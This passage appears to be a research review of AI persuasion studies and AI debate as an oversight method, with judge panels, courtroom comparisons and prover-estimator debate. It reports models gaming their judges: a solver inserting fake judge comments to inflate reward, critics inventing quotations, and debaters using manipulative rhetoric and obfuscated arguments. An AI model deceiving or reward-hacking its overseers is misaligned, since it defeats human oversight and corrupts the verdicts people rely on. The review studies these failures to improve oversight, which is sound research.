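Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether lying itself made models more persuasive by telling another model, Llama-3.1-405B, to make information up. It did not become significantly more persuasive, but the test was weak because its share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points. Across all the experimental conditions, the researchers also found no evidence that false claims added persuasive power once they took the total number of claims into account. Inaccuracy seems to have been a by-product of trying to say more,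 rather than the reason the models were persuasive.

### AI against expert human persuaders

If the number of claims matters so much, an advocate who can produce them faster should have an advantage. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with several groups of people in text conversations about British policies. One group consisted of 56 elite debaters who had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, including four world champions. They chose the issues themselves, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for a top prize of £1,000.

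The table shows how far each group moved people's opinions on a 100-point scale, compared with a conversation about something else.

| Human persuaders | Change in opinion | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Winners of an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
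| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

The coached debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have said in their place. This narrowed the gap but didn't close it. When the researchers made the AI write at human speed and keep its messages to about the debaters' length, its average fell from about 37 checkable claims per conversation to about 12, and it tied with the coached debaters.

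Listeners seemed largely unable to tell which claims were accurate. The share of a partner's claims that were false barely correlated with listeners' sense that the partner had lied or made things up (0.05, where 1 would be a perfect correlation). Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion.

Nobody argued the other side in these conversations. An opponent could have exposed some of the false claims, but a slower opponent might not have time. Suppose an AI makes 37 claims, 7 of them false, while a human opponent can make only 12 points. If each rebuttal takes one point, answering the false claims leaves only 5 for the opponent's own case. Courts and debating competitions can reduce this problem by limiting how much each side may say.

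The AI was also better at changing how much people donated, not only their opinions. In another experiment, people could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after a conversation. Compared with people who had talked about something else, those who talked to the AI gave 21 pence more on average, and those who talked to professional canvassers gave 7 pence more. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for the same charity for years.

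Most of these effects didn't last. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

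## Experiments on AI debate with human and machine judges

Most experiments on AI persuasion have no opponent arguing the other side. In AI debate, researchers add one and test whether the judge is right more often as a result.

### Debates about a text the judge can't see

The first experiments used hard reading-comprehension questions about long texts. In 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues found that one or two rounds of argument did not help people answer them. Michael and colleagues, and then Khan and colleagues, had more success with debaters who had read the text and judges who had not. In both experiments, judges were right more often after debate than after consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer. Khan and colleagues' human judges reached 88% accuracy, compared with a 60% baseline. Judges in that experiment also became more accurate when the researchers made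 the debaters more persuasive.

In 2024, Zachary Kenton and colleagues had weaker AI models judge debates between stronger ones. Some debates were about maths, coding and logic problems that the judge could read in full. On these problems, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone, and its advantage over consultancy was smaller than when information was hidden from the judge.

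Elasky and colleagues suggest that some of the early gains came from finding evidence rather than from checking arguments better. The debaters could quote text hidden from the judge, who could trust that the quotations were genuine, like the unforgeable documents in the warehouse dispute. Suppose the question is whether a character left her village to escape a debt. One debater says yes, and the other quotes a line showing that she paid it off a year before she left. A judge with the book could have found that line herself. A lone consultant arguing for the wrong answer would leave the line out.

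Later experiments used other tasks and more varied judges.

| Experiment | Task | Judges | Baseline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues | Questions about a long text | People | No debate | No improvement |
| Michael and colleagues; Khan and colleagues | Questions about a text hidden from the judge | People; Khan and colleagues also used AI models | Consultancy | Debate did better |
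| Kenton and colleagues | Maths, coding, logic and other problems | AI models | Judge answers alone | No consistent gain when the judge saw everything |
| *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* | Whether claims about COVID-19 are true | 68 people | Judge's first answer; consultancy | 63.2% to 70.1% with debate, 61.4% to 60.0% with consultancy |
| Carro and colleagues | Which of two statements about science or technology is true | 92 people (debate), 80 people (consultancy) | Judge's first answer; consultancy | 41.3% to 57.6% with debate, 51.3% to 48.8% with consultancy |
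| Liu and colleagues | Which of two suspects is guilty | 369 people | The same debates without rhetorical devices | Verdicts moved 8.6 points toward the side using a device |
| Carro and colleagues | The same statements about science or technology | Eight AI models | Judge's first answer | One clearly improved, one clearly got worse |
| Elasky and colleagues | Whether an answer to a coding or logic problem is correct | Five AI models | Open consultancy | Three improved by 14 to 16 points, two did not |

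### Judges with strong views

For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, researchers screened 650 people and chose 34 with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 who doubted the scientific consensus. These 68 participants judged specific claims, for example that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical masks. Two copies of the AI model GPT-4o debated each claim for three rounds, citing sources, and the judge could question either copy.

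| Judges' views | Right before and after debate | Right before and after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2%, then 71.1% | 63.4%, then 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0%, then 69.0% | 59.3%, then 64.3% |

Debate raised accuracy by about 7 points both among people with mainstream views and among sceptics. The researchers say it helped the mainstream group most, because its final lead over consultancy was 15 points in that group and 5 among the sceptics. But the leads differ mainly because consultancy made the mainstream group less accurate and the sceptics more accurate, and even that difference between the groups could be due to chance.

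Debate helped the mainstream judges mainly because the opposing debater stopped them from being talked out of correct answers. When they started with the right answer, they ended with the wrong one 13% of the time after debate and 36% after consultancy. When they started with the wrong answer, they ended with the right one at nearly the same rate in both formats, about 43% after debate and 42% after consultancy.

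An AI consultant arguing alone was more persuasive when it argued for the right answer. Human judges who started with the wrong answer switched 75% of the time when the consultant argued for the right one, while those who started with the right answer switched 51% of the time when it argued for the wrong one. Part of this gap may have arisen because judges who started with the wrong answer were less sure of it.

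Debate also made judges' confidence more realistic than consultancy did. The researchers measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a person's stated confidence and the outcome, where lower is better. Judges scored 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy. Someone who always said "50%" would score 0.25, which is better than the judges did after consultancy.

### Judges who start out wrong

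Carro and colleagues chose ten developments that most people know little about, such as 3D-printed organs and supersonic aircraft, and wrote ten pairs of statements about each. In one pair, the first statement was that the United States had banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and the second was that the country had paid for research on such flights and then decided they weren't viable. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended the two statements in three rounds of up to 100 words each, and the judge read the transcript.

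Initially, 41.3% of the judges chose the right statement, below the 50% expected from guessing. One reason is that about half of them held a false general belief, such as that nobody had ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft, and the researchers had written the false statements to fit those beliefs. Only 20% of these judges initially chose correctly, compared with 62% of the others.

The improvement is harder to interpret because accuracy started below 50%. If the debate had only confused people into guessing, accuracy would still have risen to about 50%. Final accuracy was 57.6% (53 of 92 people), with a 95% interval of about 47% to 67%, so this result alone doesn't rule out guessing.

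But two more groups read debates and answered again before they discussed the question with anyone. Adding them gives a better estimate.

| Group | Right before debate | Right after debate |
|---|---|---|
| 92 people who only read a debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| 127 people who later discussed it with other people | 52.0% | 63.0% |
| 105 people who later discussed it with two AI models | 50.5% | 54.3% |
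| All 324 | 48.5% | 58.6% |

The 16-point gain came from the group that happened to start lowest. The 10-point gain across all three groups is more convincing. People whose first answer was wrong changed it 35% of the time, while those whose first answer was right changed it only 16% of the time. If people had been guessing, the two rates would have been similar.

In consultancy, where people heard from only one advocate, those who started wrong switched 41% of the time and those who started right switched 44% of the time. Consultancy didn't make people more accurate, but it raised their average confidence from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale, a larger increase than after debate.

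Carro and colleagues also tested whether a debate taught people anything beyond the statement in dispute. Another 89 people read a debate and then answered a different question about the same topic. They were right 58.4% of the time, almost the same rate as people who answered the question that had been debated. Carro and colleagues take this as a sign that the benefit carries over. However, the 58.4% was not significantly better than chance, and the true difference between the two groups could be more than 10 percentage points in either direction.

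### Panels of judges

Courts often have several people decide the facts, and Carro and colleagues tested whether that helps with AI debate. They formed 72 groups of three, each made up of people who had read the same debate, and took each group's majority vote. The majority was right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. Weighting votes by confidence raised these figures to 45.8% and 65.3%.

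The researchers formed these groups afterwards by combining answers that judges had given individually. Most of the improvement came from the debate rather than the voting. In the experiments that supplied the votes, individual judges were right 59% of the time after debate. By Condorcet's formula, a majority of three such judges would be right 63% of the time if they erred independently, close to the observed 62.5%.

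Discussing the debate did not clearly improve people's accuracy. In one experiment, groups of two to four people discussed the debate online for up to 10 minutes, with a neutral coordinator. Their accuracy was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it, although they became more confident. When each person instead discussed the debate with two AI models, one defending each statement, accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, a rise that could easily be due to chance.

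Requiring AI judges to agree made them somewhat less accurate. Carro and colleagues set up panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 and instructed each copy to hold either a true or a false belief about the topic. When the panels had to reach a consensus, accuracy fell from 49% to 44%. It fell most, from 93% to 82%, in panels where most members had the true belief.

In similar panels that did not have to agree, a lone judge with the true belief gave in to the majority 29% of the time, and a lone judge with the false belief did so 21% of the time. That difference could be due to chance, but we see no sign that the truth helped a lone judge hold out. Panels of seven judges built from different AI models did improve through discussion, from 58% to 64%. Those judges also had different invented personalities, so we can't tell which kind of diversity helped.

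### Rhetorical devices

*Judge hacking* means winning an argument by exploiting the judge's predictable errors rather than by being right. Liu and colleagues tested four such tactics with their detective stories. One debater would pad its speeches, use legal or forensic jargon, rely on a logical fallacy, or keep returning to the facts it had presented first. Neither debater could invent evidence, and the other side's speeches stayed the same.

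The 8.6-point shift toward the side with the device has a 95% interval of 2.9 to 14.2 points. The estimates for the four devices were similar, from 7 points for fallacies to 11 for padding, but none was statistically significant by itself. The experiment therefore supports the claim that such devices work in general, but it doesn't show which of them do. The researchers told the AI models to use the devices, so the experiment also doesn't show how often a model arguing to win would come up with them on its own.

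Most judges did not identify the manipulation. After giving their verdicts, 55% of those who had read a manipulated debate said they had noticed bias, but so did 49% of those who had read an ordinary one. Only 30% of those who had read a manipulated debate correctly named the side that had used a manipulative device. These judges had voted for that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the others who had read manipulated debates. Spotting the device may have helped them resist it, or they may have called a side biased because they had already rejected its case. Their verdicts about the culprit were no more accurate than the others'.

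The judges' overall accuracy is more worrying. They picked the culprit about 52% of the time across all the debates, and about 51% of the time in the debates without any devices. As in the successful early experiments, the debaters could give the judges information they lacked, because the judges had not read the stories, but this time the judges did no better than chance.

The choice of suspects may be the reason. For each story, the researchers picked as the rival the innocent person whom earlier readers had most often suspected, which gave the false side plenty of material to argue from. In one story, the thief's pointed heels had left dents in a carpet, while an innocent colonel wore a baggy suit whose pockets could have hidden the stolen necklace. Among that story's judges who explained their verdicts, 29 of the 34 who relied on physical evidence were right, compared with 4 of the 16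 who relied on something else. But physical evidence helps only if it points to the culprit, and in another story the judges who relied on it did slightly worse than the rest.

Confidence did not predict accuracy for the detective stories either. The most confident judges were right less than half the time. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, accuracy rose from 61% among all judges to 75% among those who rated their confidence at 85 or more. Someone supervising an AI system could keep only the confident verdicts, but would first have to know that confidence predicted accuracy for that kind of question, and would have to discard nearly three-quarters of the verdicts.

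### Speaking order

Judges of the detective stories were right 63% of the time when the true side spoke first and 41% of the time when it spoke second. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to speaking order. They argue that they balanced the order because the true side spoke first in two stories and second in the other two.

But the speaking order never changed within a story, and there were only four stories. Among judges who explained their verdicts, 72% and 66% were right about the two stories in which the true side spoke first, and 51% and 29% were right about the other two. Those last two differed by 22 points despite having the same speaking order, a gap as large as the supposed effect of order. The true side may have spoken first in the two easier stories by coincidence. To find out, the researchers would have to run each story in both orders.

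An earlier experiment with an AI judge found the opposite pattern. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) had four AI models debate 145 moral dilemmas and matters of opinion. When the debaters took turns, the judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, favoured the second speaker in five of the six pairings. The second speaker had the last word and could answer everything the first had said. But the same was true in the detective debates, where the first speaker seemed to do better, so it is too early to say which position helps.

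Researchers can avoid much of the problem of who speaks first. In the 2026 experiment on science and technology, both debaters wrote each round at the same time, and the researchers showed the arguments in both orders. A court can't easily do either, because one side has to address the jury first.

### AI models as judges

Human judges are slow and expensive, so developers would like weaker AI models to judge stronger ones. Carro and colleagues gave the debates about science and technology to eight models, six of which appear below. An asterisk marks a statistically significant change.

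| AI judge | Right before debate | Right after debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4%* |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5%* |

The other two, both small models like Gemma, also became less accurate, though not significantly. Most of the larger models already had the facts, so a debate could add little. Gemma had more room to improve, but its final accuracy was no better than chance. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate may work best when the judge is neither too close to the debaters in ability nor too far below them. People don't fit this pattern neatly, because their disadvantage was presumably the largest and they still improved.

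To give the larger models more room to change, the researchers told them to hold a true or a false belief about each topic. Debate helped some models and not others. Gemini 2.5 Pro with a false belief improved from 4% to 20%, while GPT-5.2 with a false belief fell from 17% to 6%. These results are hard to interpret because the models were told both to answer from their assigned point of view and to change their minds if the arguments were strong enough. A judge that stuck to its false belief may have been following the first instruction.

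Giving an AI judge a person's background and beliefs can also make it more accurate. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, GPT-4o was right 69.8% of the time after debates about COVID-19, about as often as the human judges. When the researchers gave it the human judges' age, education, politics and beliefs, and shared these details with the debaters, it was right 78.5% of the time. Every kind of AI judge they tried was more accurate with debate than with consultancy.

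An AI judge's own opinions can also make sincere debaters seem more persuasive than they are. In the experiment on moral dilemmas, all four debaters won more often when they defended the view they had held beforehand. The researchers took this as evidence that lying convincingly is hard. But when the debaters wrote simultaneously, the judge picked the same side of a dilemma about 85% of the time, no matter which models were arguing. If the judge and the debaters tended to hold the same views, a debater defending its own view would often have been defending the judge's. Because the dilemmas have no right answers, the experiment can't separate the advantage of being sincere from the advantage of agreeing with the judge.

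### When a critic gives the judge something to check

Elasky and colleagues studied AI judges that could see the whole problem and a stronger model's answer. The problems came from programming contests and from ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual logic puzzles. In open consultancy, the stronger model defended its own answer. In debate, a second copy of the model acted as a critic and could agree or disagree. The researchers compared how well the judge told right answers from wrong ones in the two setups, using a score that gives both kinds of answer equal weight.

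They also reviewed the judges' reasoning to see whether each judge had worked anything out for itself or had only summarised what the others said. The last column gives the share of correct verdicts in which the judge did its own checking.

| Stronger model and judge | Task | Change in score with a critic | Judge did its own checking, without and with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 | 100%, then 100% |
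| Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 | 88%, then 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B and 35B | Code | +14.0 | 99%, then 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B and 20B | Code | +1.4 (not significant) | 82%, then 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 (not significant) | 67%, then 53% |

When a critic joined in, the first three judges kept checking and became less likely to accept wrong answers. The last two checked less and seemed to leave that work to the critic.

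In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal describe a case from each group. In the first, a program had to build a tree (a branching diagram) with a given number of points and a given total. To get the total, one counts each point together with all the points below it, then adds up the counts. The program rejected totals below a minimum, but the minimum was wrong. Without a critic, the judge checked that the program worked on the sample cases and approved it. The critic pointed out that with three points the total can't be less than 5 (3 for the top point and 1 for each of the others), yet the program would accept a total of 3. The judge worked through that case and changed its verdict.

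In the second case, a critic correctly objected that a program failed when the input was zero. The judge drew up a table of checks, wrongly wrote that the program handled zero as a special case, and dismissed the objection with high confidence.

The first critic met Laughlin's standard of demonstrability by reducing a hard question about a whole program to a small sum that the judge could do. Such an objection is useful only if the judge checks it.

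In the first three pairings, the critic was also better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, but in the last two it was only about equal and so had little to offer. Since the failures combined an unhelpful critic with a careless judge, the five pairings can't show which problem mattered more. Giving the judge simpler instructions reduced the gain for the larger Qwen pair from 14 points to about 7.

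These critics could agree with the answer, and nobody assigned them to argue for a falsehood. The gains therefore measure the value of an honest second opinion from a capable model, not the truth advantage. A critic trying to mislead could invent a counterexample, and a judge that only summarises would have no way to catch it.

Later speeches made almost no difference. When the researchers removed the rebuttals and left only the answer and the critic's first statement, the three judges that had benefited gave the same verdict in 94% to 99% of cases. Replacing the critic with a second consultant did not close the gap on the coding problems, so the critic's benefit came from more than giving the judge extra text to read. For a judge deciding a single case, one good objection seems to provide most of the benefit, though longer exchanges might matter more if developers used debates to train the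 models.

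## Which courtroom safeguards carry over to AI debate

A juror usually hears one case, but an AI debater in training may face the same judge many times. Every verdict changes how it argues next time, so it can learn the judge's weaknesses far more thoroughly than a lawyer could. However, developers can do things that courts can't, such as making both advocates copies of one model or rerunning a debate under different rules.

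### Training against one judge

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an opponent stops a model from learning to fool its judge. The researchers trained a model comparable to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style maths problems. In the one-player version, the model wrote a solution, and a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged whether the final answer was right. The judge gave eight verdicts on each solution, and the model's reward was the share in its favour. In the debate version, the same model also played a critic, which attacked the solution and was rewarded with the share of verdicts against it. In both versions, the researchers kept the judge fixed and used the true answers only to measure the results.

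Without a critic, the solver model learned to exploit the judge by adding fake comments from the judge or a critic to its solutions. By 30% of the way through training, it did this about 90% of the time. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. The solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge stayed good at telling right answers from wrong ones for much longer, and the solver's accuracy stayed near its peak.

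| What the model trained on | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| The judge's verdicts, with no critic | 72.6% |
| The judge's verdicts after debate | 74.7% |
| The true answers | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the judge's unaided verdicts and the true answers. The gain of two percentage points is small, and Kenton and colleagues care more that the accuracy lasted. A developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so can't stop training then.

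The judge needed criticism, not just a second option. When the researchers asked it to pick the better of two rival solutions, the model learned to exploit the judge even faster than in the one-player version. Critics that didn't train alongside the solver didn't help either. Kenton and colleagues suggest that exploiting a judge is so easy to learn because a trick that fools the judge may work on nearly every problem, while mathematical skills are more specific to particular problems.

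The result may not be robust. Kenton and colleagues describe a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues in which debate training also made solutions more accurate, but the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections. That experiment used easier problems and a model whose reasoning the researchers had cut short, so it isn't clear which difference mattered.

### Equal advocates and limits on speech

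Copies of one model are more evenly matched than most opposing lawyers, but one copy may have an easier job. In early runs without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and soon won on almost every problem. The judge seems to have taken longer objections to be stronger. Limits of 50, 100 or 150 words prevented this.

Irving and colleagues included both features in their original proposal, in which a model trains against itself and the debaters make only short statements. The new experiment suggests that keeping statements short is essential. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will teach models to exploit the judge unless something restricts the debaters. Word limits have a drawback, though, because some errors take more than 150 words to explain.

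Identical advocates can also misunderstand the same point, in which case neither will raise it and the judge will never learn that it was in doubt. This happens less often in court, because opposing lawyers have different training and experience.

Courts restrict what advocates may say as well as how long they may speak. Under Rule 403 of the American Federal Rules of Evidence, a judge can exclude relevant evidence if the danger that it will mislead or confuse the jury substantially outweighs its value. *Parallels between AI safety by debate and evidence law* suggests copying such rules either by training debaters not to make certain kinds of argument or by having a mediator remove those arguments before the judge sees them. A mediator could easily cut padding, which was one of the devices in the detective-story experiment. But it could remove a subtle fallacy only if it recognised it, and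 a mediator able to do that might be more useful as the judge.

A commenter on that post questioned whether the rules of evidence evolved to find the truth or to serve other purposes of the legal system.

### Penalties, exhibits and cross-examination

Small fines made the student advisers in the maths experiments much more honest, but the fines worked only because the experimenters knew the right answers. In AI debate, a liar is usually penalised only if the judge notices the lie.

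Telling a debater to be honest is a poor safeguard. In Kenton and colleagues' experiment, the standard instructions described the critic as an "Honest Broker" and misleading the judge as a failure of its role. But the critic was rewarded for winning, and training on that reward overrode the instructions. Early in training, the critic often conceded that a solution was right. By the end, it rarely did, and it behaved just like a critic instructed to attack.

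When the researchers told the solver to give wrong answers, debate training also brought its accuracy back to roughly the usual peak. They suggest that solving the problem correctly was an easier way to win. This is encouraging evidence that the truth had an advantage, but an instruction is easier to train away than a dishonest habit a model has already learned.

Kenton and colleagues also tried rewarding the critic when the judge reached the right verdict, whichever side that favoured. The critic improved only slowly. It did fairly well when it was trained just to label solutions as right or wrong, so it could learn to recognise the truth more easily than it could learn to convince the judge of it.

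Courts also rely on exhibits, and AI debate may have an advantage here because software can check some evidence automatically. When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by limiting its reasoning, the critic began inventing quotations from the solution. The judge often believed them, even though it could have checked the solution itself. A simple program could catch these false quotations. For mathematical claims, *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) suggests requiring proofs that the proof checker Lean can verify, but many disputed claims have no such proof.

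The weakened judge also did better when the solver could reply to the critic. With a reply, the solver became nearly as accurate as it had been under the stronger judge, where replying had made no difference. The replies were poorly argued, though, as the solver began using capital letters and accusing the critic.

*Writeup*, an account by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues of work at OpenAI in 2019, describes adding a form of cross-examination to debate that no court could use. A debater can question a copy of its opponent saved from earlier in the debate, which hasn't seen what came later. Suppose a debater says that a material is "strong" and later needs the word to mean "hard to scratch" in one argument and "hard to snap" in another. The saved copy has to say which it meant without knowing which answer will be convenient, whereas a human witness can always adjust her answer to fit what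 has happened since.

### False arguments whose flaw nobody can find

The case for debate assumes that a good opponent will attack the weakest part of a false argument. In 2020, Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described *obfuscated arguments*, in which a liar spreads a false argument over so many steps that both debaters know it contains a mistake but neither can say where.

Their simplest example uses a very large number that is the product of two primes. A quick test shows that the number isn't prime, but nobody knows a practical way to find its factors. A liar claims that it is prime, divides all the possible factors into ten groups and says that none of the groups contains a factor. The honest debater knows that at least one of these ten claims is false, but she has to guess which. Whichever she picks, the liar divides that group into ten smaller groups and makes the same claim about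 each. By the time they reach a claim small enough for the judge to check, it will almost certainly be true, and the liar will seem right.

Checking steps at random doesn't help much. If an argument has 1,000 steps and one is wrong, a judge who checks 20 of them will find the mistake 2% of the time. The judge also can't trust a debater who says there is an error somewhere, because a liar could say the same about a long argument that is correct.

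In this example, the judge might become suspicious of anyone who argues from a search that nobody can carry out. But Barnes and Christiano's team ran debates between people about physics problems and found that obfuscated arguments could look much like honest ones, which were also long and depended on many steps.

### Placing the burden of proof on the argument's author

*Prover-estimator debate*, the method that Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose, puts the burden of proof on the side that makes the argument, so that side loses if neither can find a flaw. It has five steps:

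1. The prover answers the question and breaks its argument into a few smaller claims.
2. The estimator says how likely each of these claims is to be true.
3. The prover picks one claim and says whether the estimator's probability is too high or too low.
4. The two repeat the process on that claim until they reach something a person can judge directly.
5. At each stage, the prover gains if it was right about the direction of the error and loses if it was wrong, in proportion to the size of the error.

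Suppose the prover is lying and exactly one of its ten claims is false, but neither side knows which. The estimator gives each claim a 90% chance of being true. The prover picks one and says that 90% is too low. Nine times out of ten, the claim is true and the prover gains 0.1. The other time, it is false and the prover loses 0.9. On average the prover gains nothing, so the estimator has resisted a false argument without finding the flaw.

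Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can do this on average against any dishonest prover, with computing effort comparable to the prover's. The effort is comparable only if each argument breaks into a few claims at a time, because their bound on the estimator's effort includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of claims. That factor is 64 for two claims and about a billion for ten.

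The method also rejects some correct arguments. An honest prover can be sure of winning only if its argument is *stable*, meaning that small doubts about the individual claims don't add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each claim has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρ × ε.

Suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and the prover claims that most studies support it. That conclusion fails only if at least a quarter of the favourable studies are wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate that ρ is 4 in this case, so if each study has a 2% chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most an 8% chance of being wrong. For a proof with 100 necessary steps, ρ is 100. If each step has a 1% chance of being wrong, there could always be exactly one wrong step, and the proof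 would always fail.

Stability also affects how many debates training requires. If the argument has d levels, developers need to run roughly ρᵈ debates before the results provide a useful signal. With three levels, that is 64 debates when ρ is 4 and a million when ρ is 100.

A prover with a correct answer still loses if it can't find a stable argument for it. The method therefore needs stability to be useful, but not to be safe. This resembles the criminal burden of proof, which allows some wrongful acquittals in order to reduce wrongful convictions. Stability is probably a better fit for questions that depend on many separate pieces of evidence, as in much of science and law, than for mathematics. A revision in July 2026 corrected an error in the main theorem caused by the original definition of stability. The theorem concerns average rewards, so it doesn't guarantee the right verdict in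 every debate. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave training experiments to future work.

### Judges with unknown blind spots

Even if an argument is broken up perfectly, a person still has to judge the last small claim, and that person may be wrong. If the mistakes are random, developers can ask several times or ask several people. Systematic mistakes are more dangerous because debaters can learn to steer the argument toward claims that judges tend to get wrong.

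*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) suggests a protection for when people are wrong on a small share of questions and nobody knows which. One debater, Alice, argues that a statement is true, and Bob tries to refute her. Bob may replace the human's answers with his own, but only on a small share of all questions, such as 1%. If Alice can still win, her argument doesn't depend on any particular 1% of human judgments being right.

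Bob must not be able to decide which answers to overrule as the debate unfolds, since he would overrule whatever hurt him. Irving's solution again uses a saved copy. The developers save a copy of Bob near the start, and that copy decides which answers to overrule. They test the copy on a sample of questions to make sure it doesn't overrule too many.

It is hard to decide which set of questions the 1% error rate should be measured over. People may be wrong about 1% of the questions they normally meet, but trained debaters may ask very different ones. If the debaters learn to ask mainly about that 1%, the human could be wrong most of the time. Irving points out that developers can at least observe which questions the debaters ask, though they would still have to assume how often people get those right.

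In a comment on the proposal, Wei Dai asked how anyone could choose the percentage without knowing the right answers. He also worried that the rule might give Bob too much power. In a debate about whether one bridge is safe, for example, questions about that bridge are a tiny fraction of all questions, so Bob might be able to overrule every answer that matters. Irving replied that developers could sometimes estimate people's error rate by paying for larger and more expert teams. Otherwise, they could raise the percentage until the system stopped being useful and then lower it a little, which he didn't find very satisfying.

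### Juries that make the same mistakes

Voudouris (2026), in *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, proposes *debate-by-jury*, in which several people judge each debate. He argues that a jury helps with one person's blind spots when the jurors' errors are fairly independent, but can make matters worse when they share a bias.

Training makes jurors' shared biases a bigger threat in AI debate than in court. If debaters are rewarded for persuading a majority, they have an incentive to exploit weaknesses that most jurors share rather than those peculiar to one juror. A misleading argument that persuades 60% of people would win over a majority of 11 independent jurors about 75% of the time.

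AI jurors seem especially likely to share their mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine AI models from seven companies whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. To measure how many independent votes the panel was worth, he used the formula

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ),

where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the answer is about 2.2.

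The majority vote of the nine judge models was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. If the models had made their mistakes independently, the majority would have been right about 94% of the time. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong in 9% of cases. Using models from different companies helped very little, and in each of the three pairs with the most similar errors, the two models came from different companies. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors slightly more alike.

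Kohli estimates that panels of people are about twice as independent. But he defined the right answer as whatever most of 100 people had said, so a mistake that most people shared would have counted as correct. People may therefore be less independent than the comparison suggests, and it provides no evidence about the shared errors that Voudouris worries about.

Other experiments with AI panels found similarly small benefits. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), using five votes from a small model instead of one raised its accuracy on one test from 46.3% to 48.2%. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best panel of three models beat the best single model by 0.06 percentage points. None of these tests involved debaters trying to mislead the panel.

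### Resolving disagreements instead of winning them

Some disputes outside court go to a mediator, who helps the two sides agree. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adapts this idea for AI. The study used 620 graduate-level questions on which two strong models had disagreed and exactly one was right. In *disagreement resolution*, the models look for the point their disagreement depends on. After each exchange, each model can keep its answer or adopt the other's. A weaker model then reads the conversation and chooses an answer. In the debate version, neither model can change sides.

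| What the weak judge saw | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Only the question | 19.6% |
| A debate | 49.2% |
| Two separate arguments, with no replies | 57.0% |
| Disagreement resolution | 62.1% |

With debate, judges did about as well as if they had picked between the two answers at random. They did better with two separate arguments, so the exchange itself seems to have made them less accurate. This is nearly the opposite of what Kenton and colleagues found, but these debaters had no training in debate and were much stronger than their judges.

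The advantage of disagreement resolution depended on which models took part. It beat debate by 21 points when the models were GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking, but by 4 when they were GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. With the second pair, two separate arguments did better than both debate and disagreement resolution. Before any discussion, the stronger model in each pair was right 64.6% of the time on average. Accepting its answer would have worked slightly better than disagreement resolution, provided somebody knew which model was stronger.

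The judge also had little to do, because the two models reached agreement in at least 96% of cases. One judge, GPT-4o-mini, accepted the agreed answer in 605 of 607 cases. Accepting it is reasonable if the models are honest and usually right, but provides almost no protection if they agree on a falsehood. Jiang and colleagues call this an "agreement trap". They assume that the models generally follow instructions, and argue that debate would be about as vulnerable to dishonest models. With stronger judges, the advantage disappeared and debate did about 3 points better.

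They didn't use the method to train models. If developers rewarded two models for reaching an agreement that the judge accepted, the models might learn to agree on whatever the judge would accept most easily. Debate at least gives each model an incentive to expose the other.

### Objections to the courtroom analogy

Supporters of AI debate sometimes argue from the example of juries. BlueDot's *Can we make AI systems safer by having them debate each other?* points out that jurors aren't experts in law or forensics, yet we trust them to decide whether a defendant is guilty. But this trust doesn't show that juries are right.

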